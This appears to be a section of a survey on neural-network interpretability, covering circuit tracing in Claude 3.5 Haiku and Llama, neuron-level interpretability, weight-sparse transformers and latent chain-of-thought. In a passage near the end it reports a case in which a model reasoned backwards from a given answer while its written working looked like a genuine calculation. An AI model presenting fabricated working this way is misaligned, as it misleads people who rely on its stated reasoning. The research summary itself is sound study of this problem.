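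A reader who can find a mistake in an argument may still not know which parts of it the model used. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) used counterfactual measurements to establish which steps in a model's text influenced a later step, then asked people to identify them. Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Even on questions where they largely agreed with one another, the majority was right only 42% of the time.

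## Intermediate steps found inside ordinary end-to-end networks

People cannot tell from a model's written working which steps it used, so some researchers look for the steps inside the network. If they find them in networks that weren't designed to show them, end-to-end networks are less opaque than advocates of discrete steps assume. Some of the systems described earlier relied on such steps. The table reader of Mou and colleagues learned its first column choices from a continuous network, and Koh and colleagues' linear probes could predict bird attributes from an end-to-end classifier. But a probe can show that the information is present without showing that the network uses it.

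### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. In the MLP blocks, neuron $i$ computes a number $a_i$, its activation, and adds $a_i w_i$ to the token's vector, where $w_i$ is fixed after training. Anthropic (2023) judged neurons unsuitable as units of study because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

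Researchers therefore trained second networks to translate neurons into more readable units, called features. Anthropic's paper *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP blocks from a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages in which it is active, then calculate how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. A circuit consists of the parts that matter for a task and the connections between them. The transcoder only approximates the model, so researchers test the circuit by changing the features' activity in the original model and checking whether its output changes as expected.

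Checks are essential because a plausible circuit is easy to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common methods can produce convincing explanations even of untrained networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which the standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

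Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could have worked out the state first. After grouping features with related meanings, the researchers found the following steps:

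1. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
2. "Capital" features activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing them on the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model name something other than a capital. A shortcut to the answer also operated alongside these steps.

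The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain this, so the model can evidently use a state as an intermediate step. It is less certain how much that step normally contributes compared with the memorised link, because the researchers chose the strength of each change. Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly.

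Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar circuit in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the output's estimated sensitivity to that activation. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into the same six groups Lindsey and colleagues found. Changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group did not. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions.

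They also measured how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour when the rest of the network is held at average values. Let $m$ be how strongly the model favours the right verb form, such as "are" over "is". For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, they define

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every unit is held at its average. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 1 with every unit averaged and 4.6 for the circuit, the score is 0.9. About 200 neurons were enough for a score close to 1. This is a narrower notion than faithfulness as defined earlier, since a circuit can reproduce an output by a different route from the model's own.

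Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. Their interventions also hold the earlier layers at set values, which guarantees some of the agreement between the circuit and the model's internal activity, so the researchers put more weight on changes in the model's answers.

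A transcoder can also match a model's behaviour using different steps from the model's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network whose true computation is known, where the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. This kind of error would hide a middle step like Texas rather than invent one, so it casts more doubt on circuits that appear to have no middle step.

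### Whether single neurons are readable after all

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence against neurons as interpretable units. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share.

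He also examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these half-neurons had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

Better tools and newer models explain some of the difference, as does the definition of a job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata counts such additions as growth of the original job, but a stricter count would treat them as separate jobs. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and on how far one looks into weak activations, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits. *Media Monitor*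 reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings.

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and write a description of each. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this restored 73% of the performance that could be restored, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what a neuron contributes.

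Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations at each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear description, an explanation that includes all the neurons in use gets longer as models grow.

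In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic interpreted the vectors $w_i$ that neurons add to a model's output. They tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

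This measure counts only the concepts a neuron adds at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the name "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts, when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its effect is easy to describe, and by this measure it adds one concept each time, but its activity alone does not reveal which of the two facts the model has recalled.

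In Part 2 of the same study, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even when neurons are readable, the computation connecting them may not be. Another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes interference weights, which connect two readable units even though the connection is useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. A reader who sees a large weight between two concepts may therefore infer a reasoning step that never happens.

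### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections in small transformers without specifying which concepts the models should learn. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained the models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron can therefore receive information from only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

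To find a circuit, the researchers removed as many parts of the model as they could while it still performed a task well. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, a second distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

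Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In simplified form, it computes

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is 1 if token $t$ is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and predicts two closing brackets if $d$ is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model closes both. Among 40 tokens they give 0.05, and it wrongly closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and the full model did make it. So did ordinary networks of similar ability. This is unusually strong evidence that the explanation was right, because anyone who assumed that the model counts brackets correctly would have predicted the opposite.

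Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, sparser models are also worse at predicting text. The researchers have not managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models to match the strongest ordinary ones. They chose three circuits that looked simple and analysed them by hand, which took about a day each. Some units also carry information in their exact values, as the concept scores did in their decimals.

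*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found that the removal procedure can produce circuits that don't match how the model works. Drori set a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The procedure still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, though it used about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

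In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The two names in the prompts used to find the circuit always differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed by picking the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the 77 successful runs found a circuit that failed when both names had the same gender, although the model was right on 81% of such prompts. These circuits relied on something like a shortcut that the model did not use. Drori mostly set removed parts to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. The results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training.

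### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some language models reason in a series of continuous vectors instead of text or discrete codes. Coconut feeds the model's last internal vector back in as its next input. CODI does something similar but trains the vectors to match the internal state of a model that writes out its reasoning. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one of six such vectors to zero and let the rest of the computation run. This changed 10–20% of answers or more on school mathematics problems in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% on commonsense questions. In several cases, zeroing one of the middle vectors had the largest effect.

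They also measured how far a change at step $t$ reaches. If $p_s$ is the probability the model gives to possible answers when it is made to answer at a later step $s$, the influence is

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_s \,\|\, p_s^{\text{changed at } t}\big)\Big],$$

the average shift in those probabilities. In written working, each step mainly influenced the next one. With continuous vectors, influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early step straight to the last. Someone who translated the six vectors into words and read them in order as an argument would therefore get a wrong idea of how the model had combined them.

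In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) call such vectors faithful encodings of reasoning. A simple linear map could recover representations of the written steps from the vectors, and small edits aimed at the correct answer changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers. However, removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95.0% when the researchers swapped the written working instead. As with the discrete codes that Wei and colleagues tested, the vectors contain information about the solution, but most answers do not depend on it. Editing the vectors can push a model towards an answer even if the model hardly uses them otherwise.

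Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) note in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* that existing methods can learn shortcuts from the question. Their model refines random noise into a set of vectors, which a decoder can translate into written working. In one version, the decoded working reached the right answer for 61.3% of problems, while the model answered 50.7% correctly. So for at least 10.6% of problems, the working reached the right answer but the model did not. They attribute the gap partly to the decoder, which can turn a slightly faulty vector into well-formed text.

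### Both approaches on the four tests

Built-in steps are much easier to compare with a reference structure. Researchers can score thousands of programs or trees automatically, but they have to label and group a circuit's features before they can compare it with anything. The figure of a quarter of prompts also rests on the researchers' own judgement of whether an account was satisfying, so it can't be compared with the table reader's share of correct programs.

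Built-in steps and circuits found in ordinary networks both have a mixed record of consistency. The parsers, which have built-in steps, often learned different trees from different random starts. The Dallas circuit appeared in two models from different companies, through two different methods, but Drori's search found different circuits even within a single trained model. Built-in steps don't have this second problem, because the model itself determines which steps are displayed.

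Some of the best results on ordinary networks come from interventions, such as the one that changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. These interventions are harder to interpret than changes to a discrete symbol because a feature can be set to any strength, while the new value of a corrected attribute is obvious, at least if the model uses yes-or-no concepts. Arora and colleagues multiplied activations by factors between −4 and 4. If an intervention sets an activation to a value the model would never produce, the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works.

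The difference is greatest when people have to use the steps. Participants without access to a model's internals found most planted errors in short mathematical solutions. Lindsey and colleagues write that an experienced person usually gets the overall picture of a circuit within one to two hours, not counting later checks. AI agents can now do part of this work, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. Someone then has to decide whether to trust the agents' descriptions.

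### Building steps in or finding them afterwards

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable design in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, a judge or doctor does not know whether the present case is among the other 10%. Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age and number of previous offences.

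Circuit tracing with a transcoder fits her description, since the transcoder is a second model that imperfectly copies the first. Her objection is weaker against studies of neurons, because neurons are parts of the model itself, though an account of 200 of them may leave much out. Her argument is also strongest for models that a person can follow from input to output, and most networks with discrete steps can't be followed that way. A person can follow the program a network writes to answer a question about a table, but the network itself is as opaque as any other.

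The best reason to study ordinary networks is that researchers can find steps nobody thought to build in. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In another case, the model started from an answer it had been given and invented an intermediate value that would lead to it. Its written working looked like a calculation, and only examining the network showed that the model had reasoned backwards from the answer. The researchers warn that their method would very probably miss some computations that matter for safety.

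Finding one route through a network does not rule out others. The network with the Texas step also had a shortcut around it, and the unexplained parts of a network may contain more routes. A program that answers a question about a table can rule out other routes, because a column it does not use cannot affect the calculation. But this does not guarantee that the steps mean what their names suggest. To find out what their models' concepts meant, Saralajew and colleagues had to blur parts of the bird images and see how the scores changed, much as other researchers experiment on neurons.
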